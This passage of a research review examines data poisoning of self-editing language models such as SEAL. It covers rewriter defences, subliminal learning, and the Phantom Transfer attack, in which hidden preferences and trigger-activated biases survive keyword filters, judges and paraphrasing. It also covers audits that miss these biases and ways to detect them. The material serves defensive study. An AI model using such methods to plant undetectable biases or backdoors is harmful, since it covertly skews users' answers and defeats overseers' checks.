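The rewriter in these experiments has advantages over SEAL's writer. It is a separate model whose weights never change, so a successful attack on the learner can't make it a worse filter, whereas in SEAL the model under attack writes the self-edits. Its prompt also includes a warning that the text is hostile, which SEAL's prompt lacks. SEAL's "rewrite" prompt is closest to plain paraphrase, the least effective method against poison without triggers. Halloran and Bhatt also discard the original text, while SEAL apparently keeps the passage in the training data.

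Having a model rewrite its own training data can still help it stay safe after fine-tuning. Yang, Pang and colleagues had the model restate the answers in a dataset in its own words before training on them. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the model responded safely to 26.5% of harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, compared with 72.7% after training on its own restatements. They argue that familiar wording requires smaller changes to the weights, so the model forgets less of its earlier training. SEAL's self-edits may have the same benefit.

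But all the datasets in that work were benign, and the method could fail with a hostile one. For maths problems, the researchers kept a restatement only if its final answer matched the original, and otherwise trained on the original. If an attacker had planted a wrong answer and the model corrected it, this check would discard the correction and keep the wrong answer in the training data.

Training on safe-looking text in the model's own words may not keep it safe over many rounds, either. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model became steadily more willing to answer harmful requests when it trained repeatedly on its own safe outputs with a harmless cue. That method trains the model to match its own token-by-token predictions, so the result may not apply to SEAL.

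An operator could place a separate rewriter in front of SEAL to clean each document, so that the self-editing model sees and trains on only the cleaned copy. This seems better than cleaning the self-edit, because the rewriter could remove an injected instruction before the self-editing model follows it.

### Removing content and retaining it

A separate rewriter would probably lose facts. Halloran and Bhatt cap each rewritten text at 256 tokens and ask the rewriter to be terse. Their prompt also states that an attacker has altered the text, even when nobody has. An unaltered passage about a war or a poisonous plant could therefore lose details that a reader would want. SEAL's training, by contrast, rewards keeping as much as possible. Researchers could measure the loss with the test questions that Zweiger and colleagues used, by rewriting the 200 test passages with the safety prompt and counting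 how many of the 974 answers SEAL no longer learned.

The severity of the conflict depends on the attack. If someone inserts "BadMagic" into the passage about the Tarn, a rewriter can delete it without losing any information about the kettle. The claim about electricity use is part of the passage's content, so a rewriter that removes it filters the attack but fails to retain the content. The rewriter needs an outside reason to think the claim is false. Retrieved examples could provide one if they came from trusted reference works on the same subject, which is a different use of retrieval from showing the rewriter what harmless text looks like.

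In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in which Llama-3.1-8B rewrote harmful web pages, keeping the information but adding context and warnings. Together with several other measures, including filtering and training on refusals, this reduced attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. The reduction is for all the measures combined, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same kind of rewriting.

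One of their examples shows that even this approach can lose facts. The original is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that lynchings were connected to racism. Its opening describes the postcard as "from a long time ago", omits the year and the town, and adds that the victims are hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention. A model trained on this opening could not answer a question about when or where the lynchings happened.

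Still, Maini and colleagues' rule that each rewritten sentence must be safe when read in isolation would be useful in SEAL. SEAL can separate a warning from the claim it qualifies, but under this rule each line about the kettle would have to include its own qualification, such as "The Tarn's manufacturer says, without independent tests, that it halves electricity use". The model would then learn who made the claim as well as the claim itself. It might still associate the Tarn with saving electricity, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants the kettle recommended.

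## Paraphrases that pass on the writer's bias

A biased rewriter can harm the model that trains on its output, even if it removes every false claim. In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait from another by training on text unrelated to that trait. If this happened in a self-editing model, a hostile document that biased the rewriter could affect the weights through sentences whose content is accurate and harmless.

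### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer containing anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, without telling it about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

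The learner could pick up harmful traits as well as harmless tastes. When earlier fine-tuning had made the writer model broadly misaligned, the learner became misaligned too, even though Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Training on numbers doesn't cause such preferences by itself. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the assistant version of the model in SEAL's main experiment. The assistant named the cat in 3.1% of answers before training, in 2.9% after training on an unbiased writer's numbers, and in 91.1% after training on a cat-loving writer's numbers.

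Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, explain how meaningless text can carry a specific preference. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ answers questions $x$ under a hidden prompt $s^*$, such as "You love cats". The average loss of the same model on those answers, under some other prompt $s$, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

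The first term, $H$, is the randomness in the answers and doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how much the predictions under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With enough data, the hidden prompt therefore fits the numbers better than any other prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts built a search method on this idea, and in 18 of 20 runs it recovered a prompt that named the right animal.

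Fine-tuning lowers the same loss by changing the weights instead of the prompt. It can do this by making the model behave as if the hidden prompt were always there, which researchers call context distillation. SEAL deliberately does something close to this, with the document as the prompt. Only the facts are meant to reach the weights, but no training step separates them from the document's other effects on the writer.

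### Why the writer and learner must start as the same model

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subliminal transfer has been reliable only between models that started from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that this is because the signal depends on accidental connections in a model's weights. In their account, a love of owls slightly changes which numbers a model tends to produce, through connections that have no meaning. A learner with the same connections can link the numbers back to owls, but other models have different connections.

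Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal comes from accidental connections or from meaningful associations, such as a cat-lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both writer and learner. Noise should have weakened a signal that came from meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They caution that accidental connections may not drive the effect in unaltered models.

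SEAL meets this condition because the same model writes the training text and learns from it. The condition would not hold if GPT-4.1 wrote the training text for Qwen, although some covert effects do pass between different models.

### Faithful paraphrases

SEAL writes prose, which an instruction can hold much closer to a source text than a list of random numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a bias can get through when the writer has to preserve the meaning of every sentence:

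1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 neutral sentences that avoided animals, on subjects such as how microscopes magnify small objects.
2. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the biased writer that it loved a particular animal. The control writer had no system prompt.
3. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at or below 0.95. They also removed any paraphrase with a word linked to the animal. For dolphins, the list included "ocean", "swimming" and "fin".
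4. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs of request and paraphrase, going through them ten times.
5. The trained copy answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

The instruction to the writer was strict. It asked for a faithful paraphrase and described the model as "a lens, not a filter". The table shows how often each model named the animal:

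| Animal | No fine-tuning | Control writer | Biased writer | Rise over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points |

In the control, training on the unbiased writer's paraphrases raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points, so comparing only with the original model would have overstated the effect of the bias.

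The dolphin and eagle results are large enough to take seriously. The elephant and wolf results are much less certain, because the statistics reflect variation between the 50 questions and not between repeated runs of the whole experiment. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, for number sequences, the random seed used to generate the data matters much more than the training seed. A new set of paraphrases might therefore give quite different figures. The wolf result (p = 0.026) would also fail a standard correction for testing five animals. Gisler and colleagues found no significant effect for dogs or flies in an earlier version of the experiment that used a different instruction.

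### Sentences that disparage the animal

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving writer paraphrase 1,000 sentences that attacked dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The eagle-loving writer did the same with attacks on eagles. The learner's preference still rose over the control by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about as much as with the neutral sentences. When the control writer paraphrased the same attacks, the learner's preference didn't change significantly, so the rise didn't come from mentioning the animals often.

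The biased writer softened the attacks in some of its paraphrases, and the first judge accepted a few of these. In one, a suggestion that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets" became a proposal to redirect funds *towards* dolphins. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rechecked a sample, and the researchers read the paraphrases it flagged. They found softened or reversed meanings in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones.

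At that rate, the 10,000 dolphin examples would include about 30 altered sentences. These could have contributed to the effect, but they can't easily explain it, because it was just as large when the sentences never mentioned dolphins. But the second judge may have missed subtler changes, and no human checked the paraphrases as a whole for faithfulness.

Similarly, a model that already favours the invented Tarn kettle might paraphrase a scathing review of it. Even if every sentence of the paraphrase were accurate and critical, training on it could still make the learner more likely to recommend the kettle. A scanner that compares the paraphrase with the review would find nothing wrong.

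### A single direction in the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning works mainly by copying one such vector from the writer to the learner.

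They measured two directions. The writer's direction is the average change that the biased system prompt causes in the original model's activations $h_0$:

$$v_{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

The learner's direction is the average change that fine-tuning causes, with a neutral prompt both times, where $h_1$ are the activations after training:

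$$v_{\text{learner}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

The learner was never given the biased prompt, but its activations shifted more and more in the writer's direction during training. In a learner trained on an unbiased writer's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

Similarity alone doesn't show that the direction causes the preference, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both models:

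| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the writer's biased prompt with its direction | Learners still acquire the trait |
| Keep the biased prompt but remove the writer's direction | Nearly all of the effect disappears |
| Add the learner's direction to the original model | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Reset the trained learner along its direction | More than half of the effect disappears |

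The first and third tests show that the direction is largely sufficient, and the other two show that it is largely necessary. Something else must also contribute, because part of the preference remained after the learner was reset.

Blank and colleagues repeated the tests with paraphrases. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to love tigers and had it reword Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, while preserving the meaning. A learner trained on the filtered paraphrases acquired the preference, and a single direction again accounted for the effect. But they chose the layer and strength separately for each test, which weakens the evidence for one fixed vector.

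This mechanism would explain why filtering the text fails. Adding a vector for tigers makes a model write about tigers, but it also changes many small habits of wording specific to that model. A filter removes the sentences about tigers but leaves those habits. The learner can best reproduce them by adopting the vector, which also gives it the love of tigers.

The writer's direction also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how well this direction changed the original model's stated preference with how well the preference passed to a learner. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.75, and preferences for the four animals whose direction had no effect didn't transfer.

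Hadley and Gultepe found evidence against this explanation. In their experiments, learners imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had biased the writer with one. Learners whose writer had a biased system prompt acquired the preference without resembling a steered model. Part of the disagreement may come from the vectors, because Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to describe each animal, not from the system prompt. But when they tried to learn a single vector directly from the prompted writers' numbers, it produced no reliable preference. The single direction probably explains much of the effect in some models, but not yet every case.

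### What a hostile document would have to do

In all of these experiments, the researchers biased the writer through a system prompt, extra training or a steering vector. None put the bias in a document that the writer was paraphrasing, and there seems to be no published test of that. A hostile document would have the same effect only if several conditions were met.

For subliminal transfer to occur, reading the document would have to change the writer's general behaviour, as an instruction to love dolphins does. The mathematics of context distillation applies to any text in the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect. SEAL presents a document as material to work on, and a passage about a kettle may barely affect how the model writes about anything else. If Blank and colleagues are right, a researcher could check this without training. They would measure the average change in activations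 that the document causes, add it to the original model's activations, and ask the model to choose a kettle. If its choice doesn't change, subliminal transfer is unlikely.

The writer would also have to produce a lot of text under the document's influence. Gisler and colleagues used 10,000 examples, whereas a self-edit might have twenty lines. SEAL trains on each line ten times, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that repetition doesn't fully make up for having fewer distinct examples. Their larger LoRA adapters acquired less of the bias from 40 passes over 10,000 number sequences than from two passes over 25,800. Mixing in other text also weakens the effect. The learner's preference faded as Hu, Koyejo and Potts replaced more of a biased dataset with unbiased numbers. In SEAL's run with 200 passages, one hostile document would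 account for only five of the 1,000 self-edits.

Limiting the update with LoRA doesn't stop a learner from picking up the writer's bias. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained learners on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving writer. A fully fine-tuned learner named the cat 3% of the time, while a learner with a rank-1 adapter named it 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that a tightly limited update favours simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than thousands of small adjustments to number sequences. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the bias.

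Results conflict for rank 32, which SEAL uses. With 10,000 examples, Feng, Springer and colleagues saw hardly any transfer of a love of cats, but Nief and colleagues saw a strong effect for wolves.

The wolf preference depended heavily on the prompt's format. At rank 32, the learner named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. SEAL's main experiment trains on bare lines of text, while a deployed assistant would normally receive questions in a chat format. That mismatch might suppress a bias acquired this way, or hide it from a tester whose prompt differs from the one users get.

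Finally, the trait would have to be one the attacker cares about and the model can pick up. Gisler and colleagues tested only preferences for animals. The results with number sequences from a misaligned model suggest that harmful traits can transfer too, but susceptibility differs widely between models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a biased prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The usual way of training the learner may partly explain such weak transfer. Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing, and got the effect in two Llama models that had shown almost none.

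Subliminal transfer from one short document therefore seems unlikely. An attacker would rarely need it anyway, because an ordinary self-edit states the attacker's claim openly. Subliminal transfer would matter most if the operator filtered the self-edit. Suppose a filter deletes every line about the Tarn's electricity use and keeps the lines about its capacity and launch year. If the document had made the writer favour the Tarn, that bias would also have influenced the wording of the remaining lines. A few such lines are probably far too few to teach the preference, but thousands written from a whole website of hostile pages might be enough.

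One change to the design of Gisler and colleagues would test this directly. Instead of receiving the system prompt, the writer would read an advertisement for the Tarn and then paraphrase the same neutral sentences about microscopes and bridges. If a learner trained on those paraphrases came to prefer the Tarn, the advertisement would have biased it without adding any facts to the training data.

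### Checking the source instead of the text

Inspecting the text can't catch this kind of bias, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

The operator of a self-editing system can fairly easily record which document and which version of the model produced each line of training text. If a document later turns out to be hostile, the operator should discard everything the model wrote while reading it, including the lines that look harmless.

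Testing the writer takes more care, because it may be biased only while the hostile document is in its prompt. The operator would therefore have to test it with the document present. A model that has just read about the Tarn will naturally mention it when asked about kettles, so a better test is to ask about other subjects and compare its answers with those it gives after reading a neutral passage about a kettle.

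Researchers are also developing ways to find a hidden bias without knowing what to look for. The search method of Hu, Koyejo and Potts usually recovered a prompt naming the animal when a diluted dataset still changed the learner's behaviour. With self-edits, it might return only a description of the document, which the operator already has. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has one writer produce several datasets, fine-tunes the same base model on each, and works from the resulting weight updates. That approach might suit SEAL, which already trains many temporary copies of one model, but an operator would have to run it on the writer with the document in its prompt.

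## A poisoned dataset that survives paraphrasing by another model

Having a different model write the self-edits may not block hidden biases, even though subliminal learning has worked reliably only when the writer and the learner start as the same model. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026, since revised), a model that favours some target, such as the United Kingdom, writes short answers to ordinary requests. The researchers delete every answer that seems to hint at the target. A model from another company that trains on the remaining answers often comes to favour the target too, even if a third model has reworded every answer first.

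### Making the dataset

The requests come from Alpaca, which has 52,000 of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the writer, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love the target and to "imbue" its answers with that love. Each request also asks for as few words as possible.
2. A keyword filter with about 100 patterns deletes answers related to the target. For the United Kingdom, the patterns include "sterling", "scones" and "lovely".
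3. GPT-5.1-mini, which knows how the attack works, rates each remaining answer three times for hidden sympathy towards the target. The researchers delete any answer that ever scores above zero.
4. The learner trains on what remains, going through it twice.

A typical surviving answer describes an API as "A software intermediary." To a reader, the dataset seems to teach only brevity. The researchers made a control dataset the same way but without the system prompt.

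The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The four main learners were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. To measure success, Draganov and colleagues asked each learner 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often it named the target. A looser count included closely related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. They also asked for the learner's least favourite, to check whether training had only made it mention the target more often. Apart from Stalin, the targets came up in at most 10% of the least-favourite answers.

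### Transfer between models

Learners trained on Gemma's answers named the target 51% of the time on average, and those trained on GPT-4.1's answers did so 37% of the time. The controls did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin dataset had almost no effect on any learner, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin.

A poisoned dataset can still work better when the learner starts from the same model that produced it. After training on GPT-4.1's other three datasets, GPT-4.1 named the target 93% of the time, while the other learners averaged 35%. Gemma's datasets, however, worked about as well on the other models as on Gemma.

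Three further learners trained on 20,000 of Gemma's answers:

| Learner | Reagan | Catholicism | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% | 0% |

The attack affected all three, but an attacker could hardly have predicted how strongly.

The mechanism seems to differ from that of ordinary subliminal learning. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) reports that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several writers mostly suppresses the ordinary effect. But when Draganov and colleagues mixed answers from Gemma and GPT-4.1 in equal parts, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22% to 44% of the time, versus 0% for the control.

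They suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text, so a liking for Britain goes with the same small choices in all of them. Some of the answers that a judge later removed give an idea of these choices. Asked for two examples of a liquid, the pro-British writer answered "Tea. Rain." The remaining answers may contain fainter versions of such choices, but nobody has identified them.

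### Eleven defences

The paper counts eleven defences that work on the data, although one of them, deleting 10% of the answers at random, is only a baseline. The table gives averages over the four main learners for Gemma's datasets:

| Target | No defence | Random deletion | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 62.5% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 40.5% |
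| Reagan | 81.5% | 82.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Stalin | 25.3% | 36.3% | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| United Kingdom | 33.5% | 41.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 50.7% | 55.7% | 47.7% | 35.9% |

The figure for Stalin rose by 11 points when answers were deleted at random, although this shouldn't strengthen the attack. Each combination of learner, target and defence had only one training run, so a difference of that size for a single target is weak evidence of a real effect.

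Paraphrasing, done by GPT-5.1-mini, was the most effective defence in the table. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but paraphrasing removed roughly 30% of the effect on average, and more if random deletion is the baseline. It did not measurably reduce the effect of the pro-British dataset. The 35.9% figure is still far above the controls.

The judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, even though it received a full description of the attack and the target. This is less surprising than it looks, because the judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that had already filtered the dataset using a similar description. The defence mostly repeated a check that the data had passed. A model that the attacker hadn't used might do better, but there is some evidence against this. According to a comment on *Subliminal learning across models*, an earlier blog post about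 the attack, the researchers showed Claude three suspect datasets and asked what the poison was, and it correctly identified only Stalin.

Three more defences did no better than having none, averaging 52% to 53%. Two of them removed answers containing unusually frequent words, and the third was a judge that wasn't told what the attack was. The same kinds of filter did catch every example of a standard backdoor with a fixed trigger word.

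The researchers tested the last five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four look for unusual clusters or outliers among vectors that represent each answer's meaning, and the attacks still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time against them. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the actual poison, which a real defender wouldn't have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

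The blog post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026) acknowledges that the nature of the poison is unknown. It can't be only in answers related to the target, because the judge would have removed those, or only in the wording, because paraphrasing would have disrupted it.

However, it could be in both. The paraphraser turned "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." into "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords." This removed a British expression but kept the writer's choice of three things that people forget when planning a party. If a bias affects which of many acceptable answers a model gives, a faithful paraphrase will preserve it. The researchers applied each defence separately, so an obvious next test would be to filter the answers and then paraphrase the rest.

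### What the attack depends on

Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca requests by how many acceptable answers each one allows, then trained Gemma-3-12B on small pro-Catholic datasets. The model named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones. Open-ended requests give the writer more freedom, which again suggests that the poison lies partly in what the writer chooses to say.

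The share of poisoned data mattered more than the amount. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the amount mattered more. A commenter on the blog post offered a plausible explanation. Clean text doesn't weaken a backdoor because it never contains the rare trigger, but a general preference affects every answer, so every clean answer works against it.

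The effect also depends on the target. In a test with 30 public figures, training on 10,000 answers raised the largest learner's preference for the target by at least 10 percentage points in only 11 cases. Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela gained more than 40 points each, while George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained none. Figures that the model already had a stronger preference for tended to gain more, though this pattern was weak in the largest model.

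### A triggered version and audits of the trained model

To plant a preference with a trigger, Draganov and colleagues made Gemma love Reagan while it reworded the requests and love Catholicism while it answered them. They filtered the results for both targets, leaving 25,000 examples, and added 25,000 clean ones. All four main models trained on this mix named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect. Neither the judge nor paraphrasing prevented the trigger from working. Using Catholicism to trigger a love of Reagan worked much less well.

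An operator who can't clean the data can still examine the trained model. The researchers first used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a judge scores the conversation. With Petri's standard prompts, the four pro-Reagan models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention. An unpoisoned model scored 6.4, so the score was almost useless for detecting the poisoning.

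Asking directly worked better, at least without a trigger. The researchers put four questions to each model, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and GPT-5 judged whether something was off:

| Model | Pro-Reagan attack | Triggered attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100% | 0% |
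| Unpoisoned Gemma-3-12B | 30% | 10% |

The perfect scores in the first column are less useful than they seem. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of the audits of Gemma and none of the audits of the other models, so an operator would often learn that something was wrong but not what. The scores are also less useful because the questions ask about favourites and loyalties, which the attack changes. For the triggered models, no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

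If the operator of a self-editing system records which document came before each update, they can ask the updated model about that document's subject and test whether names and phrases from the document act as triggers.

### Social biases in stories and code

The targets in *Phantom Transfer* are things a model could reasonably like. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on prejudices, which most assistants have learned to avoid. They first weakened the writer model's safety training by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that poor people are poor because they are lazy, and had it write stories, code or solutions to maths problems. Filters removed any text that mentioned the group. Two safety classifiers later checked five of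 the datasets and flagged no text that expressed the planted stereotype.

The test used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people probably committed a crime. The right answer is always "unknown". If a model gives $n_s$ stereotyped answers and $n_a$ answers that go against the stereotype, its score is

$$100\times\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

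A score of 0 means that the model either always answers "unknown" or guesses without a consistent direction. The table shows the average rise over four stereotypes:

| Learner | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Cho and colleagues took the highest score reached during each training run. For maths problems, no score rose by more than 2.5 points. This fits the finding about open-ended requests, since the writer of a maths solution has few choices to make.

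The attack needed both the weakened writer and the biased prompt. For stories, the two together raised Llama's score by 21.6 points. The weakened writer without the biased prompt raised it by only 4.7, and stories from a writer with its safety training intact slightly lowered it. GPT-4.1 also failed to pass on a love of Stalin. These results suggest that a writer's safety training gives some protection against biases that the training covers. It would give none against biases that the training doesn't cover, such as a preference for a particular brand.

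Learners from the writer's own model family usually picked up more of the bias. Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points with stories from a Mistral writer and by 6.6 with stories from a Llama writer. OLMo's rose by 13.5 with stories from an OLMo writer and fell by 2.7 with stories from a Llama writer.

### Looking for a hidden trait in the data or the weights

Cho and colleagues propose a score for screening a dataset before training. It measures how much more probable each answer $r_i$ to a request $p_i$ becomes when the model also reads a sentence $s$ stating the suspected bias:

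$$w_i=\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p_i,s)-\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p_i)$$

Almost any added sentence changes these probabilities a little. The researchers therefore repeat the measurement with 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable", and compare the averages:

$$z=\frac{\overline{w}_{\text{bias}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

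At a threshold of 3, the score flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. The model that scores the data has to be the one that wrote it, because scoring another model's text produced false alarms.

SEAL easily meets that requirement because the operator has access to the model that wrote the data. The operator also has to name the bias in advance, but a document about one product at least suggests which bias to test first. They could score the self-edit with "The Tarn is the best kettle" and compare the result with the scores from neutral sentences about the Tarn. But the datasets in the experiment had thousands of examples, and an average over the self-edit's twenty lines would be much noisier.

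Tracing a bias back to individual training examples also requires knowing what the bias is. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each token in a set of number sequences had contributed to a learner's preference for an animal. In one Qwen model, training on only the top 10% of tokens had the same effect on the preference for dogs as training on the whole dataset. The ranking was less useful for elephants, and scores for whole examples were nearly useless in an OLMo model. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

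By contrast, the comparison of weight updates in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* doesn't require the operator to know the trait. If $\overline{\Delta}$ is the average update over one writer's datasets on different tasks, and $S$ measures how the updates vary between them, the method computes the direction

$$\hat{u}=\frac{S^{-1}\overline{\Delta}}{\|S^{-1}\overline{\Delta}\|}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of an update that differ between tasks and leaves the direction that all updates share, which should include the hidden trait. With nine datasets from a Qwen model that had a preference for one animal, removing this shared direction from a tenth update suppressed the preference with little harm to task performance. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal an unknown trait.

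However, the method always returns some direction, and the most consistent direction may not correspond to a trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, every dataset also teaches brevity, so the method might find brevity instead. With self-edits, it might find the writer's usual style. Nobody has yet tested the method on traits that depend on a trigger.

### From a poisoned dataset to a hostile document

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attacker's model writes every training answer under a direct instruction to love the target. A hostile document only supplies context to a model that the attacker doesn't control. The instruction is a few sentences long, so a document could easily contain one like it, but the model writing the training data would have to follow it.

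SEAL's single-document updates look riskier than its run with 200 passages, because the poisoned share of the data matters and a single hostile document would supply all of the training text. But the evidence about shares comes from datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, far larger than one self-edit. SEAL's "implications" prompt may also be riskier than its "rewrite" prompt for this kind of bias, because it lets the model choose what to mention.

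The Tarn, an invented kettle, would be a poor target in any case. If the attack works through associations that models share from pretraining, it can't promote a product that was absent from their pretraining data. A country, a politician or a famous company would be a better target.

The paraphrasing experiment more closely resembles self-editing if the attacker supplies the poisoned answers as documents. Suppose an operator has a self-editing model learn a large archive of short questions and answers written by the attacker's model. The self-editing model would then reword the answers itself, and the preference might well survive, as it did when GPT-5.1-mini reworded the answers in the experiment. The attack would take thousands of entries.

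Rewriting worked much better for Halloran and Bhatt, probably mostly because they tested a different kind of poison. Their poisoned examples contained trigger phrases or openly harmful answers, which a rewriter can break up or remove. The answers in *Phantom Transfer* contain neither. One describes an API as "a software intermediary", which is correct and harmless, and any bias becomes visible only across thousands of such answers.

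Nobody seems to have tried rewriting with benign examples on a *Phantom Transfer* dataset. It might have an unintended benefit if the rewriter borrows content from the examples, because this, unlike plain paraphrase, would replace some of the biased writer's choices with someone else's.

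## When the model's own majority answer becomes the training signal

In most of the experiments so far, the training text was complete before the learner saw it. A self-editing model instead learns from its own output, so a tendency it already has can shape the training data, which may then strengthen the tendency. Test-time reinforcement learning is a simple example of this feedback. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward, whether or not it is right.

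### How a majority grows

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* to improve models on maths problems without an answer key. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each. The most common answer, $a^*$, serves as the label, and solution $i$ earns the reward

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{when } a_i = a^*\\ 0 & \text{when } a_i \neq a^*\end{cases}$$

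The model then trains on 32 of the solutions, which makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

A model can improve even when the majority vote often picks the wrong label. At the start of training on AIME, the label was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the label even when it was wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

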